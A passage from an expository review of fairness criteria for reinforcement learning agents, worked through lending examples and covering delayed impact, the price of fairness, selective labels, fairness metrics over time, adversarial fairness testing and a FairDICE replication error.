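Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a criterion that takes later consequences into account. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Their rule is

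Q\*(s, a) ≥ Q\*(s, a′) ⇒ P(a | s) ≥ P(a′ | s)

for every pair of actions, in every state and every round, with high probability. In other words, the agent may never favour an action of lower long-run value. In the two-month loan example from the first section, approving an applicant with a score of 6 has the higher long-run value, so the agent may not reject such applicants more often than it approves them. A rule based on immediate profit would have allowed it to reject them all.

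The rule is weakly meritocratic, because the agent can always toss a coin instead of favouring the better action. A firm could hire group A's candidate whenever that candidate is better, but toss a coin whenever group B's candidate is better. Jabbari and colleagues acknowledge this and regard their rule as a minimum requirement. Value in the rule also means value to the bank, so an applicant's interests count only as far as the reward includes them.

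*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* uses the name "demographic parity" for a criterion about returns, where the expected returns for any two groups may differ by at most ε:

|J(s, g) − J(s, g′)| ≤ ε

If the reward is profit, this compares what the bank earns from each group. In the table's first row, it earns 0.08 per applicant in group A and 0.04 in group B. The bank could equalise these figures by halving its lending to group A, which would not help anyone in group B.

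Social welfare functions avoid this problem by rating the whole list of people's returns. In their survey, Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, describe three principles behind one family of them. Impartiality means that it doesn't matter which person gets which return. Equity means that moving some return from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if the total stays the same. Efficiency means that an outcome everyone prefers must rate higher, so giving nothing to anyone can't rate as well as giving something to everyone. The generalised Gini function combines them:

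W(v) = w₁v₍₁₎ + w₂v₍₂₎ + … + w_n v₍ₙ₎

where v₍₁₎ is the lowest return, v₍ₙ₎ is the highest, and the weights decrease from first to last. Suppose one policy gives three people returns of 1, 6 and 9, and another gives them 4, 5 and 5. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first policy scores 3.3 and the second 4.4, although the first has the higher total. If the first weight is 1 and the others are 0, only the worst-off person counts.

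The α-fair function instead sums v^(1−α)/(1−α) over all people, or log v when α is 1. An α of 0 gives the plain total, and a very large α again gives priority to the worst-off. Whoever chooses the weights or α is deciding how much total benefit to give up for a more equal distribution.

With repeated decisions, it also matters whether the function rates expected or actual returns. If a bank has one loan and tosses a coin between two applicants, their expected returns are equal but their actual returns are not. Repeating the toss every month would even out their shares over time, but only if the same two people keep applying.

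### How a fair decision can widen a gap

Many researchers now doubt that fairness criteria for single decisions protect people in the long run. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) and *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) both raise this concern. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) makes an influential argument for it by modelling how one round of lending affects a group's average credit score.

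In their model, from which the score rules in the first section come, a borrower with repayment probability p gains c₊ points by repaying and loses c₋ points by defaulting. The expected change from a loan is therefore

Δ = p × c₊ − (1 − p) × c₋

The change in a group's average score is the sum of Δ over the people who get loans, divided by the size of the group.

Suppose that in the example with 1,000 applicants, a repayment adds one point to the applicant's score and a default now subtracts two. On average, a loan then raises a score of 7 by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points and lowers a score of 4 by 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 points. The groups start with average scores of 6.4 and 5.2, a gap of 1.2.

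| Constraint | Change in A's average | Change in B's average | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.56 | +0.28 | 1.48 |
| Statistical parity | +0.56 | −0.04 | 1.80 |
| Equality of opportunity | +0.56 | −0.08 | 1.84 |

Both fairness criteria leave group B with a lower average score than it started with, because they lead the bank to lend to people who will probably default. Liu and colleagues call this active harm. If a default lowered a borrower's score by only one point, group B's average would rise by 0.24 under statistical parity and by 0.32 with no constraint. They call this smaller gain under parity relative harm.

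The unconstrained bank does no active harm here. It breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.8, while a borrower's score rises on average when that probability is above 2/3, so every loan the bank wants to make also helps the borrower on average. It still widens the gap, since more people in group A qualify. It also neglects borrowers between the two thresholds. A borrower with a score of 6 and a repayment probability of 0.78 would gain 0.34 points on average, at an expected cost to the bank of 0.02. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average score directly, subject to a limit on lost profit. This works only if the bank can predict how loans affect scores.

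They tested the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with Black applicants making up 18 per cent of the population and white applicants 82 per cent. They assumed that a repayment raises a borrower's score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned it, statistical parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equality of opportunity had about the same effect on that average as maximising profit. When a default cost the bank ten times what a repayment earned it, neither criterion lowered the group's average score.

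Equality of opportunity did slightly more harm than statistical parity in the invented example, but less in the real data. Liu and colleagues proved that either criterion can do more harm than the other, depending on how scores are distributed in the two groups. They also found that fairness criteria are more likely to help if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group. The evidence therefore doesn't rule out using these criteria, but it does count against assuming that they always help. The real data supplied the score distributions, but the score changes were assumed, and the model covers only one round.

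Alexander D'Amour, Hansa Srinivasan and others extended the lending model to many rounds in 2020. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) reports that an agent constrained by equality of opportunity widened the credit gap more than a profit-maximising agent did, but also gave the disadvantaged group significantly more loans. The simulation can't show whether that group was better off, because the answer depends on whether loans or credit scores are the better measure of its welfare.

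### Why exact fairness can make learning slow

A criterion based on long-run value includes delayed effects on the reward, but the agent must learn those values before acting on them. Jabbari and colleagues proved that if an agent must follow their rule while it learns, the time it needs to get close to the best policy can grow exponentially with the number of states. Ordinary algorithms need only polynomial time, which grows far more slowly.

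The proof uses a chain of states. Moving right takes the agent one state further, and moving left returns it to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5, except the last, which may give 1.

1. If the last state also pays 0.5, both moves always have the same long-run value, so the rule requires the agent to choose them equally often.
2. The agent can't rule this out until it has seen the last state, so until then it has to toss a fair coin at every step.
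3. In a corridor of 21 states, reaching the end takes 20 moves to the right in a row, which needs about 2.1 million steps on average. An unconstrained agent can get there in 20.
4. Each extra state roughly doubles the expected time.

Allowing slightly unequal probabilities helps only a little. If the agent may move right 55 per cent of the time, it still needs about 350,000 steps, and the number of steps continues to grow exponentially.

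A different relaxation, approximate-action fairness, works better. It applies the fairness rule only when one action's long-run value exceeds the other's by more than α. Discounting makes events in the distant future worth less than α, so the agent can ignore them and only has to explore a limited number of steps ahead. Jabbari and colleagues built an algorithm, Fair-E³, whose learning time is polynomial in the number of states but exponential in 1/(1 − γ), and they proved that no algorithm with this kind of fairness can avoid that exponential dependence. With two actions and a discount factor γ of 0.99, this part of their bound alone exceeds 10^30, so the algorithm may still be impractical.

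The theorem concerns learning, not the final policy. Some optimal policy always satisfies the exact rule, so an agent that already knows the values can be both fair and optimal. A bank could therefore avoid the delay by training its agent in an accurate simulator, where unfair choices affect no real applicants. The result is also a worst case, and many environments are easier than the corridor. It doesn't apply to statistical parity or equality of opportunity, which are different constraints.

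Exploration that breaks the rule can help disadvantaged groups. Many fast learning algorithms are "optimistic", meaning they favour actions they know little about. Jabbari and colleagues note that this often violates their rule, but Gajane and colleagues describe a hiring study of 88,666 job applications in which an optimistic algorithm more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected and improved the quality of the selection. Methods that only predicted from past data selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

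### Equal at each step, in total or in the long run

A designer who wants fairness over time has to decide whether the groups should have equal rates at each step or over the whole period. D'Amour et al. found that equal true positive rates at every step don't guarantee equal rates over the whole simulation. Suppose a bank approves 50 per cent of the applicants who would repay in the first year and 90 per cent in the second, in both groups. If group A has 20 such applicants in the first year and 80 in the second, the bank approves 82 of 100. If group B has 80 and then 20, it approves 58 of 100. The totals differ because most of group B's applicants applied in the first year, when the approval rate was lower.

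Equal Long-term Benefit Rate, a method that Xu, Deng and colleagues presented at a machine learning conference in 2024, compares totals instead. It requires

Σ S_A,t / Σ D_A,t = Σ S_B,t / Σ D_B,t

where S is the supply of loans to a group at time t and D is the group's demand for them. A bank could satisfy this by refusing all of group B in one year and all of group A in the next, if both groups had the same number of applicants each year. That wouldn't help someone who needed a loan in the first year. The result also depends on the period over which the evaluator adds things up.

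Other definitions concern people's later circumstances instead of the decisions. They might require groups to end up with similar average scores, however many loans each group received. *Simulating Eutopia* argues for measuring such outcomes in lending and criticises work that measures only disparities in immediate predictions. This approach targets the harm that Liu and colleagues described, but it requires a model of how decisions change people's lives, and a bank is responsible for only part of that change.

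Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, try to separate that part from the rest. They measure how much each person's qualifications, such as a credit score, improve over the whole process. Their criterion, qualification gain parity, requires the average total gain to be the same in both groups. To find the source of a disparity, they compare the real policy with two imaginary ones. The first never makes a loan. The second moves people through the same states as the real policy, but counts only the gains they would have made there without a loan. If V is the expected total gain under each policy,

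V(real) = [V(real) − V(second)] + [V(second) − V(first)] + V(first)

The first bracket is the policy's direct effect, the second is its delayed effect, and the last term, called the spurious effect, is what would have happened anyway.

Suppose two applicants both start with a score of 6. The one in group A gets a loan in each of two months, repays both and gains 2 points. People with a score of 7 would gain 0.2 points a month even without a loan, while this applicant would gain nothing at 6. The applicant in group B gets no loan and loses 0.1 points a month for reasons unconnected with the bank. The disparity is 2.2 points, which divides as follows:

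| Effect | Group A | Group B | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Delayed | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Spurious | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The delayed effect is 0.2 because the first loan moved the applicant to a score where people improve by themselves.

Benefit fairness requires that people who would gain equally from a loan have an equal chance of getting one. It removes the disparity in the direct effect if potential gains are distributed the same way in both groups throughout the process. Otherwise, the two aims can conflict. In three simulated lending settings, Lear and Zhang trained agents to reduce the disparity in total gains, and these agents did so better than three existing methods. Training reduced the direct effect more than the delayed one. Adding benefit fairness tended to lower the bank's profit.

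Equal gains also preserve any initial gap. If both groups in the example with 1,000 applicants gained one point, their averages would still be 1.2 points apart. Lear and Zhang offer a second version that includes the starting difference, so the user has to decide whether the bank should be responsible for closing it.

### The price of fairness

Each of these criteria can cost the decision-maker something. In the example with 1,000 applicants, statistical parity reduced the bank's profit from 76 to 60, a loss of 21 per cent. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, define the price of fairness as the largest such loss over all possible cases:

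PoF = max [ 1 − (best profit under the constraint) / (best profit) ]

Their constraint is that the groups' average scores may differ by at most α after the decisions. They proved that in a single round the price approaches 1 (a loss of all profit) as α approaches 0, even if the groups are almost identical.

A second invented case shows how this can happen. Two groups have 1,000 people each, and everyone has a score of 4 except for ten people in group A, who have a score of 7. The group averages differ by 0.03, which is the most the constraint allows. Only loans to those ten people would be profitable, but each would raise group A's average and break the limit. The bank can't raise group B's average to compensate, because loans at a score of 4 lower it. It could lower group A's average with bad loans, but these would cost more than the ten good ones earn. The bank therefore makes no loans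 and no profit, although the two groups' scores overlap by 99 per cent.

Over many rounds, the price can be much lower. Jabbari and Wang study investment policies, which lend to people whose scores are likely to rise even if their first loans lose money. The bolder policy in the two-month example does this on a small scale. If scores keep rising, borrowers eventually reach the maximum score, and the early losses become small compared with the later profits. Under certain assumptions, the price falls to nearly zero while the gap between the groups narrows.

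Some of those assumptions are strong. In one version, the probability of default must be very low for everyone who gets a loan, and it must fall by at least two thirds each time a repayment raises a borrower's score. In the loan example, it falls only from 0.22 to 0.10 between scores of 6 and 7. Another version relaxes these conditions by letting the bank lend to the same person several times before it updates the score.

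Both versions also assume that group A's advantage comes from applicants worth investing in rather than from having fewer people the bank would never lend to. The example with 1,000 applicants breaks this assumption. If everyone with a score of 7 eventually reached 10 and everyone with a score of 4 stayed there, the averages would be 8.8 and 6.4, and the gap would double from 1.2 to 2.4.

Jabbari and Wang also simulated a million people over 100 rounds. Their investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than policies that maximised immediate profit, kept the expected gap small, or forced it to zero in every round. The repayment probabilities in this simulation did not meet the condition on falling default rates, so the result may hold more widely than the proof. However, the population was artificial, and rejection never hurt anyone's score. The bank must also be able to absorb the early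 losses, and equal group averages don't guarantee fair treatment for any particular applicant.

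## Computing fairness metrics from the data an agent leaves

A bank has to calculate its chosen fairness criterion from its own records. These list whom the agent approved and when, which is enough for statistical parity. Most other criteria also depend on who would have repaid, and the bank can observe repayment only for applicants the agent approved.

### Missing outcomes for rejected applicants

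Selective labels are outcomes, such as repayment, that a decision-maker sees only for approved applicants. The simplest approach is to compute the fairness criterion on approved applicants alone. Valdrighi and colleagues proved that this can miss a disparity in the whole population, and that it never shows one for equality of opportunity.

The proof for equality of opportunity is short. If the records contain only approved people, the share of good borrowers whom the agent approved is 100 per cent in both groups:

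P(a = 1 | y = 1, a = 1, A) = P(a = 1 | y = 1, a = 1, B) = 1

The disparity would be zero even if the agent rejected nearly every good borrower in one group.

The same thing happens with two other criteria in the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, where the bank approves everyone with a score of 7 and nobody with a score of 4. Qualification parity compares the shares of people who would repay, and accuracy parity compares the shares of correct decisions.

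| Criterion | All applicants, A and B | Approved applicants only, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Equality of opportunity | 90%, 60% | 100%, 100% |
| Qualification parity | 80%, 60% | 90%, 90% |
| Accuracy parity | 84%, 72% | 90%, 90% |

All three gaps disappear because the approved applicants have the same score in both groups. An agent trained to reduce the disparity among approved applicants would therefore have no gap to reduce.

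### Filling the gaps with predictions

The bank could instead train a model to predict whether each rejected applicant would have repaid, and use these predictions in place of the missing outcomes. Let r be a group's rejection rate and ε the model's average error on the people rejected, which is the predicted repayment rate minus the true one. The bank's estimate of the share of good borrowers in the group is then wrong by r × ε. Subtracting one group's estimate from the other's gives the formula for qualification parity:

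observed disparity = true disparity + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

Suppose 60 per cent of group 1 and 70 per cent of group 0 would repay, so the true disparity is −0.10. The bank rejects half of group 1 (r₁ = 0.5). Of those rejected, 40 per cent would repay, but the model predicts 60 per cent (ε₁ = 0.2). If the predictions for group 0 are right on average (ε₀ = 0), the observed disparity is −0.10 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.

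If the bank rejected only a quarter of group 1 and the model's error stayed the same, the observed disparity would be −0.05. An agent rewarded for closing the observed gap could do so by rejecting more of group 1, without making anyone in that group more likely to repay.

For accuracy parity, the error term has the opposite sign. For equality of opportunity, the error multiplies each group's rate:

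observed rate = true rate × (1 − rε / q)

where q is the share of the group that the bank counts as good borrowers after adding the predictions. A model that is too pessimistic about rejected people makes the bank look better. In the example with 1,000 applicants, 40 per cent of people with a score of 4 would repay. If the model predicts 10 per cent, the observed rates are 97 and 86 per cent, and a gap of 30 points shrinks to about 12. If it predicts that none of them would repay, the gap is zero again.

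### An agent that lends in order to learn

Valdrighi and colleagues showed that the true disparity stays within a limit if the observed disparity and the error term are each within half that limit (equality of opportunity needs a stricter version of this condition). The bank can't measure the error term directly, because it concerns rejected people. The researchers estimate it from borrowers whom earlier versions of the agent approved, using importance weights to make them resemble the people now rejected. As in off-policy evaluation, large weights make the estimate less certain, and anyone the agent might reject must have had some chance of approval before.

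The SELLF algorithm adds two penalties to PPO. One applies when the observed disparity exceeds half the limit. The other increases with the importance weights, which encourages the agent to approve some doubtful applicants so that the model can learn from them. In a lending test, the observed and true disparities diverged when this second penalty was weak. The strongest version made the agent approve too many people and produced the largest true disparity of any setting.

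The researchers tested SELLF in three semi-synthetic environments, which start from real data but change by assumed rules. These simulate lending, bail decisions based on American criminal records, and the selection of Brazilian students for an exam course. The limit on disparity was 0.05. In these tests, the existing fairness methods POCAR and ELBERT measured disparity only among accepted people. The "oracle" is a version of POCAR that is given the true disparity.

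| Method | Lending disparity | Lending, final funds | Bail disparity | School disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.38 | 1,625 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| POCAR | 0.37 | 1,627 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| ELBERT | 0.30 | 1,630 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Oracle | 0.05 | 1,157 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

In lending, where the criterion was equality of opportunity, POCAR did little better than an agent not trained for fairness. SELLF met the limit (the paper's text gives its disparity as 0.05, not 0.03) and earned more than the oracle. Every agent started with 1,000, so SELLF gained 246, about 60 per cent less than PPO's 625. No method met the limit in the school environment, where the students' starting positions had more influence than the agent's decisions.

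SELLF also met the limit in lending when it always rejected applicants whose chance of approval was below 25 per cent, which breaks the assumption that everyone has some chance of approval. A harder problem is that SELLF learns by deploying its policy. Training took 500,000 simulated steps, and a real bank would have to pay for the bad loans among them. Valdrighi and colleagues accept that learning this way may be infeasible when the stakes are high, and leave a version that learns from old records for future work.

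### How far back to look

Even if the bank knew every outcome, it would have to choose the period over which to compare the groups. Suppose an agent approves 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B from January to June, then reverses the rates from July to December. If each group has as many applicants in the first half as in the second, both have an approval rate of 50 per cent for the year, so statistical parity holds even though the rates differ by 60 percentage points in each half. The starting date also matters, since a six-month audit from April to September could find no gap.

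Shorter periods reveal such swings but contain fewer people. Suppose an agent gives every applicant a 50 per cent chance of approval, regardless of group, and the evaluator looks at 100 applicants, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. The groups' approval rates will differ by about 13 percentage points on average through chance alone.

If the period includes nobody from group B, that group's approval rate is zero divided by zero. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, found that some fairness metrics for recommender systems crash for this kind of reason, and that some can never reach the best or worst score on their own scale. Small samples can limit statistical parity in a similar way. With ten applicants from one group and three from the other, the approval rates can be equal only if the agent approves everyone or nobody.

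*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that stores the history needed for these calculations. For each interaction, it records the state, the action, the reward and a feedback signal, which can show whether the action was correct. Feedback may be missing or late. For example, an employer learns how well someone works only after hiring them. A person can belong to several groups, and membership can change over time, as when a cardholder travels and makes purchases from another continent. Each fairness measure converts a stretch of this history into a number, where 0 means exact fairness and a negative value means a violation.

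FAReL normally uses only the most recent interactions, because individual fairness compares people in pairs and 1,000 people form 499,500 pairs. It can also give older interactions less weight. With a discount factor of 0.95, a decision made 50 steps ago counts for 8 per cent as much as the latest one. This avoids a sharp cut-off, but someone still has to choose the discount factor.

The researchers tried windows of 100 to 1,000 interactions in simulated hiring and fraud detection. In hiring, window size affected individual fairness more than group fairness. In fraud detection, it affected every measure, and group fairness improved as the window grew. Some of that improvement may come from the measurement, because a longer window averages out gaps that a shorter one would show. To find out whether the agents really became fairer, an evaluator would have to score all of them on the same set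 of windows.

### Trade-offs that nobody knows in advance

Many fairness methods combine reward and fairness in a single training objective, so the designer has to weight the two before seeing what the agent can achieve. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty to PPO for gaps between agents in past rewards and in predicted future rewards. The designer sets the penalty's strength, λ, without knowing how much it will lower rewards. In a resource-collecting game where some agents move more slowly than others, the penalty reduced the gaps but also lowered rewards, by a similar proportion for slow and fast agents.

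Cimpean and colleagues let the user choose a trade-off between reward and fairness measures after training. Their agent treats reward and each fairness measure as separate objectives and learns many policies in one neural network. The user then chooses among these policies, discarding any that another policy matches or beats on every objective.

In the hiring test, an agent builds a team of 100 employees from applicants modelled on the Belgian population and has to treat men and women fairly. The simulator gives each applicant a suitability score and provides the framework with the correct decision, even for rejected applicants. The test therefore does not have the problem of selective labels, which a real employer could not avoid.

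The table shows three of the policies trained for reward, statistical parity and individual fairness. The researchers added up the unfairness over each episode, so lower values are better in the last two columns. An agent trained only for reward reached 46.5.

| Policy | Reward | Unfairness between groups | Unfairness between individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.7 | 1.3 | 76.8 |
| 2 | 17.6 | 0.5 | 50.9 |
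| 3 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 31.7 |

Policy 3 treats similar individuals most alike but has the lowest reward and the largest gap between men and women. An employer could reasonably prefer any of the three policies, and would have had trouble specifying that preference beforehand.

The paper's summary describes the loss of reward as minor, but this is hard to reconcile with its detailed hiring results. In the main tests with several objectives, all the policies listed earned at least 15 points less than 46.5, a loss of about a third or more. Agents trained only for reward already did well on group fairness in this simulation, which means that much of the lost reward went toward improving individual fairness.

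Two measures of individual fairness ranked the policies differently. The first compares the agent's decision probabilities across all pairs of people, and the second compares each decision with those for the five most similar people. Policies trained on the first measure had unfairness totals of 31 to 37 on it and 51 to 84 on the second. Policies trained on the second had totals of 3 or less on it, but over 100 on the first.

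Some nearly perfect fairness scores probably come from a trivial policy of hiring every applicant. In one test, 70 per cent of applicants were men and the reward included a bonus for hiring them. Five of the ten policies listed had no gap in hiring rates overall, among suitable applicants or among unsuitable ones. Their other scores are also consistent with hiring everyone. An agent that does this meets all three criteria whatever bias the reward contains, so an evaluator should check the hiring rate itself before trusting a disparity of zero.

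The fraud agent decides which card payments need an extra identity check and must treat customers from two continents fairly. The fairness measures conflicted more here than in hiring. Policies that favoured reward did worse on predictive parity, which requires that flagged payments be equally likely to be fraudulent in both groups. Results for individual fairness depended heavily on the formula for how similar two payments are, although that formula made little difference in hiring. Outside a simulator, the company also wouldn't know some of the outcomes, because it would learn about fraud in payments the agent didn't flag only from random checks or customers' reports.

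### Searching for unfair episodes

All these results are averages over ordinary simulated episodes, which can hide rare cases of very unequal treatment. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, search for such cases deliberately, much as an adversary searches for weaknesses. Their agents work in teams, and fairness means that the members of a team collect similar rewards. They measure this with Jain's index:

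(Σx)² / (N × Σx²)

where x is each agent's total reward and N is the number of agents. Three agents with rewards of 3, 1 and 2 score 36 / (3 × 14) = 0.86. If two agents share the reward equally and the third gets nothing, the index is 0.67. An episode counts as a failure if its index is at or below a threshold, which was 0.67 or 0.80 depending on the task.

The search works in rounds:

1. The program runs the trained team from random starting points and records what happens.
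2. A model predicts which episodes are likely to be unfair, and a second score shows where the agents were nearly undecided between actions. The program keeps the most promising episodes on these two measures.
3. It creates variants by joining parts of two episodes, or by returning to a recorded moment, moving the agents slightly and letting them continue.
4. It counts a variant as a failure only after running it and measuring the actual rewards.

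Wang and Xie compared FairTest with random testing and three existing search methods. The table gives the average number of failures over ten runs for agents that each learned independently.

| Task | Random testing | Best of the other three methods | FairTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering landmarks | 84 | 546 | 1,127 |
| Collecting food | 4,702 | 6,576 | 20,592 |
| Chasing prey | 883 | 499 | 4,523 |

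Every method had a stated budget of 18,000 episodes, yet FairTest found more failures than that in the food task. It also runs 7,500 random candidates at the start of each of its three rounds, or 22,500 in total, not counting the variants. The budget therefore seems to leave out some of FairTest's runs, which may make the comparison unfair to the other methods. But the extra random runs can't explain the whole lead, because at the rate random testing found failures, they would add only about 105 in the landmark task.

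These counts don't show how often the teams behave unfairly in normal use. Random testing is a better guide. It found failures in about 0.5 per cent of episodes in the landmark task and 26 per cent in the food task. The counts also depend on the thresholds, which Wang and Xie set so that failures would be clear but not too frequent.

Applying the search to lending would require a different definition of failure. One rejected applicant is not evidence of a disparity between groups, so each test would have to cover many applicants. A program could vary the starting population or the state of the economy and look for conditions where the gap between groups becomes large.

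### A coding error that looked like robustness

Simulated results also depend on the code behind them. The FairDICE method learns from old records and tries to balance several objectives, which can represent different groups of people. It imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that support a fair balance. A setting called β controls how closely it follows the records. FairDICE's developers reported that it worked well over a wide range of β, which would be useful because a hospital or bank can't safely try many settings.

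Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, tried to replicate the results and found an error in the code for tasks with continuous actions. The code should have multiplied each action's weight by that action's log-probability, but it multiplied every weight by every log-probability and added up all the products. If two actions have weights of 0.5 and 1.5 and log-probabilities of −1 and −3, the correct sum is −0.5 − 4.5 = −5, but the faulty sum is (0.5 + 1.5) × (−1 − 3) = −8. With these log-probabilities, the faulty sum would be −8 for any two weights that add up to 2.

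The program always scaled the weights to the same average, so they had no effect. FairDICE was copying all the recorded actions equally, which is why β seemed not to matter. The original developers confirmed the error and said they were preparing a revision. Like the defects in the charging simulator, the error had gone unnoticed because the resulting policies looked reasonable.

After correcting the code, Adema and colleagues found that results depended strongly on β. With most values, the method did worse than plain copying, and no rule for choosing a good value worked across tasks. The corrected method clearly beat copying on one set of expert records for a simulated running robot. In small tasks with discrete actions, which the error did not affect, most of the original claims held up. For example, an agent trained on records of random behaviour learned to visit three goals about equally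 often.

The method produced less fair results when the records were biased. When 80 per cent of the recorded visits went to one goal, Jain's index peaked at about 0.7 to 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for balanced records. In a simulated society of 100 people, the method came close to a fair policy when it learned from random decisions. It failed when it learned from unfair decisions, which are what a bank has on record if it wants to correct past discrimination.

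### What official guidance covers

ISO and IEC have also published guidance on bias, but it does not include a fairness test designed for reinforcement learning agents. Their 2021 technical report on bias in AI systems, ISO/IEC TR 24027, covers every stage of a system's life and includes systems that continue to learn. The group measures it describes, such as demographic parity and equality of opportunity, compare sets of individual decisions. The title of the 2024 specification on treating unwanted bias, ISO/IEC TS 12791, limits it to classification and regression, which predict categories and numbers.

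A bank could still apply the measures in the 2021 report to its agent's approvals each month. It would have to decide for itself how to estimate the missing outcomes of rejected applicants, how many months to combine, and how to account for the agent's effect on later applicants.
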